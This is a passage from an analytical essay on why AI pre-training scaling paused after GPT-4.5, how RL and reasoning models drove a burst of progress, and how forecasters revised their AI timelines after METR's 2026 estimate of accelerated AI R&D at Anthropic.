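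On broader tests, GPT-4.5 did about as well as expected from its compute. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates the effect of pre-training compute from eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so its methods probably changed little between them. With ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 was on or above this trend.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a similar result. In data that Epoch AI published in 2026, GPT-4.5 performed about as expected, scoring 137.6, two points above the trend for models without reasoning training. GPT-4.5 is one of the ten models used to fit that trend, so its own score pulls the trend towards it. It scored four points below Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model released three days earlier. A month later, an updated DeepSeek-V3 scored 137.1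 with far less training compute, so GPT-4.5 was poor value for the compute it used.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The estimate covers only the final training run. Counting experiments, GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was set to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

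Epoch AI uses rough costs to explain why the run was smaller. With the old method, a model like GPT-4.5 might need $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance after only $20 million of pre-training. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

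OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. RL is slower on a larger model, and scaling it up would have required more experiments and more training tasks than OpenAI had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023.

Kourabi and Patel (2026) go further in their SemiAnalysis piece *RL Environments and RL for Science*. They report that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. OpenAI's later loss figures support this for o1 and o3, whose pre-training losses were almost identical to GPT-4o's. So at OpenAI, the gains from RL and longer thinking did come first.

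### Gemini 3

Google relied much more on pre-training. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pre-train it. They think the share rose for Gemini 3, released in November 2025, but was still small compared with other labs'. They also credit Google, and to a lesser extent Anthropic and xAI, with significant gains from larger pre-training runs. These are outside estimates rather than figures from the companies.

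Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 on Epoch AI's index, 3.4 points above GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released five days earlier. If the estimates are right, Google took the lead while it could still have scaled up RL a lot at low cost. This counts against the premise that competing labs always pursue the cheapest improvement next, unless large models cost Google less than they cost OpenAI.

### The larger models of 2026

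In April 2026, Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview generally because of the large increase in its capabilities. Instead, it gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI, and kept the details secret.

The claim that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters is a rumour. The news site AInauten traced it to a report on another website and found no announcement or technical paper from Anthropic to support it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has speculated, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. In 2025, You told Transformer that he didn't expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027.

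OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later the same month. According to press reports, Altman had told staff in March that the company had finished pre-training a model code-named Spud and expected to have a very strong model within weeks. The timing suggests Spud became GPT-5.5. OpenAI's published training losses have fallen much faster since early 2026, which is firmer evidence that pre-training was improving again. But better data and methods also lower the loss, so the figures don't show how much of the change came from compute.

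In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 is now out, but outsiders can't check the prediction directly because OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute. The faster fall in loss is consistent with the prediction.

### Why pre-training paused

Only weak evidence supports the simplest explanation, that larger runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. GPT-4.5 lowered OpenAI's pre-training loss and matched or beat the trends for models without reasoning training.

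A shortage of good text fits the 2024 accounts better. Several labs still improved their pre-training in 2025 and 2026, so the shortage can't have been a hard limit. These labs may have found better ways to use synthetic text, or got more from the text they had.

Chips were also scarce. According to You's estimates, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. A model 100 times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic.

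Very large models were also expensive to run on the hardware of the time. A standard Nvidia server linked eight chips, which had 640 gigabytes of memory between them if they were H100s. At one byte per parameter, a model with 640 billion parameters would fill that memory and leave no room for users' text. Labs had to run a larger model across several servers, with slower connections between them, or wait for racks that link 72 chips. RL also involves running the model, so it has the same problem. This would help explain GPT-4.5's high price and OpenAI's decision to concentrate RL on a smaller model.

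It might also explain why Google acted differently, since its TPU chips connect in larger groups. This limit is easing for other labs too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Finally, people often compared GPT-4.5 with models that had reasoning training, which hid how much it had improved on GPT-4o. A fairer test would have given GPT-4.5 the same RL. But this doesn't explain all the disappointment, because OpenAI staff were comparing Orion with GPT-4, and the Sonnet model that reportedly beat Orion at coding was not a reasoning model either.

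Most plausibly, pre-training still worked but improved models much less per dollar than RL did, especially for a lab that couldn't serve a very large model cheaply. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote in 2025 that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". His view is close to the burst argument, which explains OpenAI's choices better than Google's.

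### Has progress slowed since the burst?

Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning-model record rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when o1-mini and o1-preview appeared. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the record for non-reasoning models had risen by only 6 points a year.

The method assumes that reasoning models are the right place to divide the data. When Epoch AI earlier looked for the point where the trend changed, it found that progress accelerated by 90%, from about 8 points a year to 15, beginning in April 2024, five months before o1. The underlying scores may explain the earlier date. The record barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then rose by 11 points in the next year even with reasoning models excluded. The average of 6 points a year combines a flat year with a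 fast one, so reasoning models can't account for the whole acceleration.

To look for a burst followed by a slowdown, it helps to divide the reasoning-model record into three periods of about seven months.

| Period | Record-setting models | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to April 2025 | o1-mini to o3 | 10.4 | 18 |
| April to November 2025 | o3 to Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 | 10 |
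| November 2025 to June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 9.4 | 17 |

Over the first two periods, an early burst of progress seemed to be fading, but progress then sped up again around the time pre-training improved. This pattern is only suggestive, because the 90% range for a single score is often three to six points wide, and one early or late release can change the rate for a whole period.

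The index also has a limited scope, and Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Other measures showed a smaller change. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that the length of software tasks models complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was roughly 50% faster. Greenblatt had thought a large increase in RL might produce a much bigger jump, but it didn't.

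### How forecasters changed their minds

In 2025, Ord thought that the shift from pre-training to RL and inference should push back forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, since the RL gains that took little compute were nearly used up and longer thinking takes extra compute every time a model is used. Progress through June 2026 doesn't show the slowdown this implies. His analysis of how much compute RL and inference need could still be right, because other sources of improvement may have made up the difference.

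Tillman thinks inference-time scaling has probably sped up general progress already, and that compute extrapolation could matter more than the original gains. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had predicted in March 2025 that pre-training, RL, inference compute and agent scaffolds would all keep producing gains, and concludes that so far they have.

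The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the largest recent change in forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's forecasts only slightly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

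Their main evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was about AI speeding up research rather than about inference compute. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The baseline includes the first year of reasoning models, so METR is measuring an acceleration beyond the initial burst of progress that came with those models.

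METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Their simple extrapolations mostly put the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One reaches it by the end of 2027 by assuming that progress continues at its recent rate, without further acceleration.

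The METR estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Epoch AI's public data show even less acceleration. The record score rose by about 15 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then by about 18 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.2 times as fast. No model beat that record by mid-August, and counting those two months removes the acceleration. METR also saw results for unreleased models, so the public data may lag.

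There is also a dispute about the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, focuses on a broader quantity, which includes the compute that researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

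software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). If the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress becomes twice as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration after accounting for the growth in R&D compute.

This matters for how long the acceleration can last, because AI help could keep growing as models improve, whereas growth in R&D compute depends on chips and money. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But an 11-week investigation can't rule out limits that appear only at a larger scale.

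### Telling a burst from a lasting change

The capabilities index offers one fairly quick test of whether the burst has ended. If the record rose at its old pace of about 6 points a year after Claude Fable 5, it would reach about 166 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models predicts 170 by then, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. A record below 166 would be evidence that the burst had ended, while one near 170 would mean that the faster pace had lasted more than two years. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, so anyone making this comparison should first recalculate the older scores and the trend with the new method.

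Other observations would show where the gains come from:

- **Scores at a fixed token budget.** If new models improve only when they use more tokens on the same tasks, labs are still drawing on longer thinking. If they also improve at the same budget, their training is getting better.
- **Pre-training loss per unit of compute.** If the loss keeps falling quickly from one large run to the next, pre-training has become a continuing source of progress again. A single sharp drop after a pause could just be the result of new data centres. To distinguish more compute from better methods, outsiders would need the compute figures as well as the losses.
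- **Progress when R&D compute grows more slowly.** If AI help is the main cause of the acceleration, much of it should persist when a lab's supply of chips stops growing so fast. If Tadepalli is right, a large part should disappear.
- **Tasks that are hard to check.** A speed-up limited to mathematics and programming could end as labs run out of such tasks to train on, while similar gains in open-ended work would suggest a broader change.
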